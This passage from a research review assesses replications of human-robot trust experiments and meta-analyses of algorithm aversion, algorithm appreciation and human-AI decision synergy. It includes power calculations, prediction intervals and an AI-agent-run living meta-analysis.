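Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) also started from research without robots. Earlier researchers had reported that people tend to give computers answers that make a good impression, an effect called social desirability. Leichtmann and Nitsch replaced the computer with a humanoid robot and used a power analysis to choose a sample of 107. A humanoid gives stronger social cues than a computer, so the effect should have been at least as large, but they found no significant effect. The result is mildly reassuring for researchers whose robots ask participants for ratings, since politeness towards the robot would inflate its trust scores.

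Wijnen and colleagues (2020) repeated a human-robot experiment in virtual reality, replacing the physical robot with a simulated one, and did not find the original results. Their study had 38 participants. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size gives only about 22 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.4. The original finding may have been wrong, the simulation may have removed something essential, or the repetition may have missed a real effect by chance.

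Strait and colleagues (2020) had more success. Three teams, in Germany, Mexico and the United States, tested 47, 51 and 72 people on the joint Simon effect. In the Simon effect, people respond faster when a signal appears on the same side as the key they have to press. The effect normally disappears if a person has only one key, but can return when a partner sits beside them and operates the other. Researchers have often taken this to mean that people keep track of the partner's task as well as their own. Here the partner was a NAO robot. The study was a conceptual replication of earlier research, but because the three teams followed the same procedure, they also checked one another's results.

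Gunes, Broz and colleagues (2022), who include Strait, report in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* that the effect held across the three sites and was no stronger when people saw the robot as more of an agent. *Crisis Ahead?* differs on a hypothesis about how participants perceived the robot, reporting that the teams could not test it at all three sites because two of them lost data. The main result is therefore much firmer than any conclusion about perceptions. But it concerns reaction times, and a person may automatically take account of a robot's task without trusting the robot.

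A successful 2024 replication with 189 participants directly studied trust in robots with several identities. People may trust such a robot's body and the identity speaking through it to different degrees. In the original online experiment, participants watched a short video of two free-flying robots doing a maintenance and survey task. The yellow robot, Honey, stayed with the participant, while the purple one, Bumble, flew away. If the 189 people had been split into two equal groups, the study would have had about 78 per cent power for an effect of 0.4.

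Gunes and colleagues describe three more replications from the 2020 Human-Robot Interaction conference, which had invited such work for the first time:

- Sandygulova and colleagues adapted a system in which children learn handwriting by teaching a robot. It also worked for Kazakh, and the most effective style of help from the robot depended on the child's gender.
- Pereira and colleagues repeated a test of a robot that coordinates its attention with a person's. Adults who watched online felt that the robot had more social presence when it did this, but the researchers did not find the same result with children who interacted with it.
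- Li and colleagues took the "ghost driver" method to Europe. A hidden driver makes a car appear to drive itself, and researchers record how people respond. As in earlier work elsewhere, the response was related to the size of the group.

Some teams also repeat a result within a single paper. Law, Scheutz and Malle found that a robot's touch affected people's overall trust in it and made the robot seem more comforting but also more inappropriate. Their second study showed the same general pattern when a handshake came before the touch. Flook and co-authors ran two independent laboratory studies of robot errors, with 160 people in all. They measured trust by questionnaire and behaviour, and found that errors reduced it slightly. Neither study detected a difference between types of error, but a difference between two small effects is harder to detect than the effects themselves.

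### Why these cases give no replication rate

The table shows the smallest effect each main replication could reliably detect. The calculation assumes one comparison between two groups, equal in size except in the social facilitation study. A study in which each participant went through every condition could detect smaller effects.

| Replication | Kind | People | Effect detectable with 80% power | Outcome |
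|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the loop, new robot | Conceptual | 140 | 0.48 | Most results not replicated |
| Being in the loop, same robot | Direct | 200 | 0.40 | Most results not replicated |
| Being in the loop, online | Online comparison | 396 | 0.28 | Most results not replicated |
| Social facilitation, first experiment | Conceptual, human observer only | 45 | 0.86 | No significant effect |
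| Social desirability | Conceptual | 107 | 0.55 | No significant effect |
| Virtual-reality robot | Conceptual | 38 | 0.93 | Original results not found |
| Joint Simon effect | Conceptual, three sites | 47, 51 and 72 | Not comparable (within-person effect) | Main effect found |
| Robots with several identities | Repeat of an online study | 189 | 0.41 | Replicated |

Only the three studies by Ullman and colleagues are strong evidence against an original result. Leichtmann and Nitsch could have detected a medium-sized effect but might well have missed a small one. The social facilitation and virtual-reality studies could reliably detect only very large effects.

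Counting each project once gives two successes out of six. Even if the six were a random sample of the literature, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 78 per cent, so the field's true replication rate could be very low or fairly high. Adding the three conference papers would bring the success rate closer to half.

The repetitions are not a random sample either. Ullman and colleagues chose to repeat a study they distrusted, which made a failure more likely. Irfan and colleagues had planned a new experiment and published a preliminary step that failed. The conference asked for replications, and its organisers encouraged negative results, but researchers still chose which studies to repeat and which results to submit. No one can tell whether these choices make the count too low or too high.

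Databases of replications make such cases easier to find. FLoRA collects replication attempts from across the social and behavioural sciences, and Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences*, want researchers to use such records routinely. A success rate calculated from FLoRA's studies of people and AI would have the same problem as the count of six, because a database can include only the studies that someone chose to repeat. The rate would also depend on the counting rule. Ullman and colleagues' project could count as one failure or three, or as a mixture of outcomes if each finding had its own entry.

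### Hardware, code and novelty

Researchers can often repeat a questionnaire study using only the published paper, but to repeat a robot study they also need the robot. Gunes and colleagues distinguish three types of robot. Mass-produced commercial robots suit direct replications because other laboratories can buy the same model, if they can afford it. Kits are easier to modify, but two laboratories may assemble them differently. Custom-built robots are the hardest to copy because their makers rarely publish assembly instructions.

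The software is often missing too. Gunes and colleagues cite a check of the 800 papers from a major robotics conference in 2017. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers could run, and 15 of those needed extensive manual work first. Those papers covered robotics in general, but experiments with participants depend on the same kind of code. If a replication team has to rewrite it, their robot may pause longer before answering or turn its head at a different moment, and either change could affect how much people trust it.

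Good preparation can overcome much of this. Strait and colleagues used shared software tools so that all three sites could run the same experiment, and published the hardware requirements, room layout and analysis code. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), by a German robotics facility and an international team, describes how a research assistant with no robotics experience replicated a fairly complex experiment in two laboratories on different sides of the world. With enough documentation, a psychology department could repeat a robot study without hiring an engineer.

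Studies with children are even harder to repeat, because a few years' difference in age can change how a child responds to a robot. Spitale and colleagues reviewed 325 such studies from 2020 to 2022 and found gaps in how they reported basic facts such as the children's ages and session lengths. Privacy rules can also prevent researchers from sharing recordings of children.

However well an experiment is documented, later participants may have more experience with robots than the original ones did. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that many people in past experiments were meeting a robot for the first time and knew robots only from films. Suppose a friendly voice raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations in newcomers and not at all in people who have used robots before. If 80 per cent of the original participants were newcomers, the average effect would be 0.4, and 98 people per group would give 80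 per cent power. If only 30 per cent of participants are newcomers ten years later, the average effect falls to 0.15, and the same power requires about 700 people per group. A replication with 100 per group would probably fail to detect the effect, even though the original result was correct.

A replication that fails for this reason looks just like one that fails because the original result was a false positive. Researchers can help later teams tell the two apart by recording how much experience each participant has with robots. A replication team could then check whether the effect still appears among participants who are new to robots, although it would need enough of them.

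### What online and video studies can replace

Online studies avoid most of the hardware problems and make large samples affordable. Ullman and colleagues tested nearly twice as many people online as in their direct replication. An online study can be a direct replication if the original participants watched a video, as in the experiment with Honey and Bumble, because a new team can show the same file, changing only the participants. If the original participants stood next to a robot, a video version is a conceptual replication, and a failure to find the effect may mean only that it requires a physical robot.

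Li and colleagues ran the ghost-driver study both on location and online, and found that the online participants were less convinced that the car was driving itself. An online replication can therefore weaken the experimental manipulation. Researchers can guard against this by asking participants what they believed and by testing a smaller group in person to see how far the answers differ.

In the study by Pereira and colleagues, the robot's behaviour impressed adults who watched online, but the researchers detected no such effect in children who interacted with it. The two groups differed both in age and in whether they met the robot, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

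Video works well for studying first impressions, such as whether a robot looks competent or its apology seems sincere. It is a poor substitute for a real robot when studying how people behave near a machine that could hurt them, because viewers risk nothing by saying they would follow a robot through a smoke-filled corridor. Virtual reality could in principle fill some of this gap, because participants can move around and act, but Wijnen and colleagues' study was too small to show whether people treat a simulated robot like a real one.

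### The Many Robots project

A group of researchers wants to organise replications across many laboratories. Their model is Many Labs, a series of projects in which psychology laboratories around the world ran the same experiments. They held their first workshop in 2024 at RO-MAN, an annual conference on robots and human communication. The workshop's announcement, *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies* (IEEE RO-MAN, 2024), describes the size of the field's replication problem as "yet unknown". The group planned to write a playbook for large replications and offered participants co-authorship.

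IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the page for the group's second workshop, lists four questions left open after that workshop: which studies to repeat, which robots to use, how to recruit enough laboratories, and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate. The second workshop concentrated on the first question, so in 2025 the project was still choosing its experiments and had no results.

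The speakers at the second workshop included Paul Robinette, who co-wrote a 2016 paper on people who trusted robots too much in emergency evacuations, and Maha Salem, who co-wrote a 2015 paper on whether people cooperate with a faulty robot. Both papers report well-known trust experiments and would be useful candidates for repetition for anyone interested in oversight, but the two researchers' attendance does not mean that the group has selected them. Participants also worked on reporting guidelines, and several speakers belonged to a group that is writing a formal standard for the design of human-robot studies.

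A shared project would largely solve the problem of sample size. Ten laboratories could each test 30 people, about as many as a typical robot study has now, and split them evenly between two conditions. The combined 300 participants would give 80 per cent power to detect an effect size of 0.32. The laboratories could also see whether the effect varied between countries. All ten would need the same robot, so an expensive model could exclude some laboratories.

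The organisers want to choose studies for their theoretical or practical value, because critics accused earlier projects of picking studies that were easy to run, famous or likely to replicate. This is a sensible way to decide which findings deserve an expensive test, but it will not produce a replication rate for the field. The most valuable studies may be better designed than most, or they may have become famous because their results were surprisingly large. To estimate a rate, the group would also have to repeat some studies drawn at random from the published literature.

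## Pooled results on trust in algorithms and aversion to them

Researchers seldom repeat trust experiments, but they often pool the results in meta-analyses. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average preference for humans over AI. The individual results ranged from strong dislike of AI to a clear preference for it, so the average is a poor guide to how people will respond to a particular system.

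### How a meta-analysis weights studies

A meta-analysis gives more weight to large studies because their estimates vary less from sample to sample. In the simplest version, a study's weight is 1 divided by its sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error. A study with 200 people per group then counts about 13 times as much as one with 15 per group.

This version assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Trust researchers use different systems, tasks and participants, so most of them choose a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary:

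weight = 1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, known as heterogeneity. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published analysis behind Zehnle and colleagues' article, reports a τ² of 0.25, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With that much heterogeneity, the study with 200 people per group gets only 1.5 times the weight of the one with 15.

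Random-effects weights can give exaggerated results from small studies more influence on the average than simple weights do. Suppose the true effect is 0.4, the large study reports 0.4, and the small study reports 0.96, which is its typical significant estimate for an effect of that size. The average is 0.44 with the simple weights and 0.63 with the random-effects weights.

Results from the same study also tend to resemble one another. The 440 results came from 172 studies in 72 articles, and Zehnle and colleagues' model accounts for this by separating variation between articles from variation within them. The variation within articles was slightly larger (a standard deviation of 0.37 against 0.33), so even results from a single team differed widely.

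### Average effects and the range around them

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, a negative d means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human. The average was −0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. That interval shows how precisely they have estimated the average. Someone introducing a new system needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall:

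prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(τ² + standard error²)

The prediction interval runs from about −1.2 to 0.8. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are above zero, where people favour the AI, and more than a quarter are below −0.5. Adding studies would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between studies.

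Many papers instead report I², the share of the observed variation that chance cannot explain, which was 96 per cent here. I² depends on sample size as well as on how much the true effects differ. With the same spread of true effects, studies with 15 people per group would give an I² of about 65 per cent. A lower I² in a literature of small studies therefore doesn't show that the studies agree.

### Looking for missing studies

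A meta-analysis can include only the results its authors can find. To look for missing results, researchers draw a funnel plot of each study's estimate against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should spread evenly on both sides of it. If journals have rejected small studies with null results, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by measuring whether estimates change systematically with their standard errors. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is symmetrical, finds the new centre, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each. Selection models estimate how much less often non-significant results are published than significant ones. If they are published a third as often, each non-significant result in the data counts as three.

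All three methods can mislead. Suppose researchers expecting an effect of 0.8 recruit 25 people per group, and researchers expecting 0.3 recruit 175. If both are right and publish everything, the small studies will still show larger effects, and Egger's test may indicate publication bias where there is none. Trim-and-fill would then add estimates for missing studies even though none are missing. Selection models need many significant and non-significant results, and they usually assume that publication depends only on the p-value.

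Research on aversion poses a further problem because results in either direction are interesting enough to publish. If labelling advice as an algorithm's never had any effect, and journals printed only significant results from studies with 15 people per group, the published effects would average about 0.88 in size, ignoring direction. The funnel plot would look symmetrical, the average effect would be near zero, and reviewers would conclude that the effect depends strongly on context. Such selection cannot explain most of the spread in Zehnle and colleagues' data, because their studies averaged about 440 people. At that size even an effect of about 0.2 is significant, so selection alone would not produce so many large effects.

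The tests can also give conflicting results, as they do in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a *Psychological Bulletin* review of 442 results from 163 studies. The reviewers ran them separately for different kinds of task. Among tasks that called for personal treatment, Egger's test found no significant asymmetry where AI seemed more capable than people (p = 0.10), yet published studies reported much less aversion than unpublished ones. Where AI seemed less capable, Egger's test was significant (p = 0.002) and published studies reported much more aversion. Both gaps were about 0.8 standard deviations, larger than the average effects. The review's supplement lists very few unpublished papers, so the gaps could easily come from a handful of unusual studies.

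### What raises trust in robots and AI

The best-known meta-analysis of trust in robots is by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011). They collected 29 studies, of which 10 supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental comparisons. Trust was most strongly associated with characteristics of the robot, especially its performance. It was moderately associated with the environment, and they found little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the analysis in 2021 and identified more factors that affect trust. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023) then pooled 65 articles on trust in AI. The AI's reliability predicted trust, as did several factors unrelated to performance, such as how humanlike the AI seemed.

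The claim that performance matters most rests on a comparison between sets of experiments, and 11 experiments are too few for a precise comparison. Suppose six of them vary performance and three vary something about the person, each has 15 people per group, and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 across experiments. The average effects of the two sets would have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to be significantly different.

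The ranking also depends on how much experimenters varied each factor. Scharowski and colleagues' failing chatbot lowered trust scores by about two standard deviations, but experimenters can't vary a participant's personality that drastically. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent might affect trust less than a friendly voice. Trust questionnaires also include questions about whether the system is reliable, which favours performance in the ranking.

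Newer evidence supports the weaker claim that performance matters a good deal. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it did equally well and −0.11 when it did better. The difference between the worse and better cases was significant (p = 0.011), although only 28 results involved a worse AI and 35 a better one. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also lists capability among the characteristics that significantly influence acceptance of AI.

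If performance drives trust, people should trust a machine and a person about equally when the two perform equally well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that matched the two on performance, and found no significant difference in trust as measured by either behaviour or ratings. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of a difference, strongly supported equal trust on the behavioural measures but was inconclusive for ratings. The ratings also varied widely between studies, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. People still rated the artificial partners as less competent, despite their equal performance.

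### The experiments behind "algorithm aversion"

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how seeing an algorithm make mistakes affects people's willingness to use it. Participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

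The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answers, another saw the model's predictions and the correct answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose either their own predictions or the model's for all of the next ten rounds, which determined a bonus of up to $10.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, which had final samples of 206 to 1,036 people. In the admissions task, people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held in all four studies that tested it, including one where the alternative was a stranger's predictions.

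The table shows correlations, converted from the published test results, between seeing both forecasters perform and choosing the human. The comparison group had not seen the model perform.

| Study | Choice | People compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own predictions or model, admissions | 271 | 0.38 |
| 3a | Own prediction or model, airline passengers | 309 | 0.12 |
| 3b | Direct replication of 3a | 783 | 0.15 |
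| 4 | Stranger's predictions or model, admissions | 264 | 0.23 |

A random-effects average of the four estimates is about 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.33. This corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in people's choices. The first study gave by far the largest estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues disclosed that they ran study 3b because similar studies before 3a had produced weaker results. This disclosure makes the finding more credible, but the average leaves out those weaker results. In both airline studies, about 15 per cent of those who passed the opening check left before the main choice. If people who had to complete practice rounds left more often than those who had none, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

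The researchers also argue that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms. In all four studies, seeing the model make mistakes significantly reduced confidence in it, by about 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, but seeing the human make mistakes significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one study.

But people started with more confidence in the model than in themselves. In study 3b, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who practised lowered their estimate for themselves to 8, a fall of about half in both cases. On this measure, people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's, and much of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction to an inflated expectation.

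### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference by asking a different question. In their judge-adviser experiments, everyone received the same numerical advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight of advice was higher under the algorithm label in all three of these tasks:

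| Task | People | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers preregistered the second and third experiments and asked 119 academics to predict the result of the third. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 11 points less.

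Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, leaving out the practice rounds. With 403 participants, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66 per cent chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be people's ordinary confidence in their own judgement.

The two papers are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Later papers have nevertheless cited those experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

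Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals. Unlike the online participants, the professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. This would matter for oversight, since many overseers are experts, but the accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts. For one of them, participants were advised that an event had a 12 per cent chance of happening, and it then happened.

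### Does aversion appear after visible errors?

In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze and Darrah found algorithm appreciation in a preregistered experiment designed to make aversion as likely as possible, including by showing participants the algorithm's errors. They also report that most advice-taking studies find either appreciation or no difference, and that the few reporting aversion have methodological problems.

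In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues describe two preregistered studies with the same outcome. Participants saw feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and still discounted its advice less than identical advice from a human. Both reports are conference abstracts without sample sizes or effect sizes. They share two researchers and both tested advice that combined a human with an algorithm, so they may describe some of the same data.

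In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants in a preregistered online experiment to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, after telling them that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists. They had no record of past errors, so the result bears on general aversion and not on the effect of seeing mistakes.

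These retests count against the strong claim that people who have seen an algorithm err will prefer a human. They do not refute the weaker claim that errors reduce people's willingness to use an algorithm. If people start by giving algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 and human advice 0.30, and these weights fall to 0.36 and 0.28 after they see errors, they still show algorithm appreciation, even though the weight on algorithmic advice fell more.

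To measure that difference, researchers would have to vary both the source of the advice and whether people see its errors. This is an interaction, and detecting one of 0.2 standard deviations would take more than 3,000 people. Until someone runs such a study, the evidence supports three claims to different degrees:

- Seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues found this four times, once in a large direct replication, although all the studies came from one team.
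- People punish an algorithm more than a human for the same error. The confidence ratings support this, but the estimates of perfect predictions do not.
- People who have seen errors end up preferring humans. This happened when participants had to choose one forecaster for every round, but not when they could adjust their answers towards advice.

The first claim is separate from general algorithm aversion and is better supported. It is also consistent with the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback made students much less willing to follow a chatbot with a bad record. That experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it provides no evidence on the second claim.

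### Two syntheses from 2025

The review in *Psychological Bulletin* tries to predict when people will prefer AI. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each setting on how capable AI seemed and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting a product's sales. In all other settings combined, they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

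The supplement gives 80 per cent prediction intervals for each kind of setting. The figures below exclude eight outliers.

| AI compared with people | Personal treatment | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| More capable | Necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Less capable | Necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Less capable | Unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

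Three of the four intervals include zero, and 95 per cent intervals would be wider. Even in the setting most favourable to AI, people would prefer the human about one time in five. The framework therefore improves on a single average but cannot reliably predict the result of one new study.

The finding may also be partly circular. Coders who think AI is good at a task probably share that belief with the participants, so the finding may just be that people choose whichever adviser they expect to do better. The reviewers tried replacing one or both ratings with how analytical or emotional the task was, and none of these combinations identified settings where people significantly preferred AI. Capability still made a large difference when they paired it with emotion, with average effects of 0.07 and 0.18 where AI seemed more capable and −0.50 and −0.53 where it seemed less capable.

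Zehnle and colleagues' average hides similar differences between settings. If 38 per cent of settings had an effect of 0.27 and the rest had −0.50, the average would be −0.21, although no setting had an effect of that size. The average also depends on which comparisons researchers chose to make. About 80 per cent of the 440 results compared AI with a human expert, and these averaged −0.27, while comparisons with non-experts averaged 0.01. With equal numbers of each, the overall average would have been about −0.13. The difference between experts and non-experts helps explain Logg and colleagues' results, because most of their human advisers were other study participants.

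Many of these results are not evidence of aversion in the strict sense, which requires the algorithm to do at least as well as the human. The dataset does not record relative performance for 275 of the 440. Where the AI was better, the average of −0.11 was not significantly different from zero.

People also responded less negatively to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05) than to AI that acted largely on its own (−0.28). *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, attributes the difference to users wanting to be able to override the system. This explanation is plausible and encouraging for human oversight, but the two sets of studies may differ in other ways, such as how much was at stake.

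The average effect size was −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards, compared with −0.42 in those from 2015 to 2019. For judgements of competence and performance, the average in the recent studies was 0.02. The newest studies date from 2023, so the data don't cover how people respond after years of regular chatbot use. Zehnle and colleagues have opened their dataset to new results, and these should eventually fill that gap.

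They also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. Their separate comparisons give this little support:

| Feature of the study | Average with it | Average without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Rewards tied to choices | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour as the outcome | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| More than a text description | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

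None of the differences is significant, and two are in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Combining several features might reveal a trend that no single feature shows, but these figures do not justify assuming that aversion will disappear in real workplaces.

The two syntheses also differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to them (−0.83, from 13 results), whereas the *Psychological Bulletin* review found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. The second finding applies to settings where people already favoured AI, so both could be true, but a designer could not tell from them whether giving a system a body would help. Context can even reverse aversion within a single industry, such as tourism.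 Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that aversion grew in luxury and high-stakes travel, and weakened or reversed in standardised hotels and in embarrassing situations.

### Interventions against aversion

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. The most effective approach was to change the circumstances of the interaction, for example by telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful or by presenting the task as more objective. The average effect of such changes was 0.55.

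The larger figure, 0.55, is the highest of three subgroup averages, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. A team planning for an effect of 0.55 would recruit about 52 people per group, but it would need nearly 300 per group if the true effect were 0.23.

These interventions also have a different goal from human oversight. Telling reviewers that colleagues found an algorithm useful doesn't help them recognise its mistakes, and could make them more willing to accept its output whether or not it is right. Dietvorst and colleagues observe that people use algorithms more readily when they don't see them err. Hiding errors would easily reduce aversion, but overseers need to see those errors to learn when to step in.

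## Pooled results on people and AI deciding together

Studies of aversion measure whose advice people take, but an organisation that pairs its staff with an AI system also needs to know how good the resulting decisions are. Two large meta-analyses found that, on average, people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Augmentation and synergy

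Let H be the average score of people working alone, AI the score of the system alone, and HAI the score of the two together. Then

human augmentation = HAI − H

human-AI synergy = HAI − max(H, AI)

If a person scores 70 per cent, the AI 80 per cent and both together 77 per cent, augmentation is +7 points and synergy is −3. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 7-point gain, although the customer would score 3 points higher by letting the AI decide alone. With a standard deviation of 10 points, Hedges' g is 0.7 for augmentation and −0.3 for synergy.

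Augmentation measures what the AI adds to the person. Human oversight depends on what the person adds to the AI, which is HAI − AI, or −3 points here. This difference equals synergy when the AI alone outperforms the person alone, but when the person is better, synergy equals augmentation.

### The 2024 results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They preregistered the analysis and included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, which is how most human oversight works.

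| Results pooled | Number | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In decision tasks, participants chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The two differed significantly in synergy (p = 0.006), but the gain for creation tasks could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.48). MIT Sloan's press release spoke of "much potential" in creative work, which is about the strongest claim that 34 results can support. Even if the gain is real, it may not apply to approving or rejecting an AI's output, which is a decision task.

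Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. People scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People scored 81 per cent at identifying birds, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

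That may be right, but part of the pattern follows from the definition of synergy, which requires the combination to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. When people are better alone, the AI's advice only has to help them, but when the AI is better, they have to improve on the AI. AI advice helped people more when the AI was better (0.73, against 0.39 when people were better), but the combination still performed worse than the AI alone.

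The results also varied widely. The true effects on synergy had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the prediction interval runs from about −2.4 to 2.0. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are above zero. Average synergy was −0.25 where the AI explained itself and −0.21 where it did not, so explanations accounted for little of this variation.

Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93 per cent, against 75 for the therapists alone and 87 for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Accuracy was 84 per cent, against 67 for people alone and 75 for the AI alone. In the third, people edited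 summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the newer studies in this set, from 2022 and 2023, show no overall synergy or loss. That looks like progress, but the other comparisons suggest a different reading:

| Year | Synergy | Together against AI alone | Together against people alone |
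|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Between 2021 and 2022, the lead of people and AI deciding together over people alone barely changed, while their lead over the AI alone rose sharply. The most likely reason is that the later experiments happened to use AI systems that were weaker relative to their participants.

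### A meta-analysis that updates itself

For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to do the analysis and repeat it on a schedule as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, whereas the 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of system. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English that report how people performed both alone and with the AI. The papers don't have to report how the AI performed alone.

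The researchers began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows the citations to and from every paper that qualifies, then does the same for each newly accepted paper. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. A screening agent kept 2,403 of them after reading titles and abstracts, and another agent kept 420 of those after reading the full papers. It then extracted 1,955 results, including means, standard deviations, sample sizes and the features of each task.

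The researchers checked the pipeline, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 series, by reviewing 30 papers per stage themselves and having Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, audit another 30. Claude agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The agreement rates are weaker evidence of accurate screening than they appear. The pipeline rejected about 84 per cent of records at the first stage and 83 per cent at the second, so if the auditor sampled from all decisions, an agent that rejected everything would have scored nearly as well. However, all of the auditor's full-text disagreements involved papers it could not open. The extraction check, which found no errors, is more useful, although with 30 papers it could have missed an error rate of up to about 10 per cent.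 Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check and want larger, independent audits.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Experiments behind the synergy estimate | 106 | 54 |

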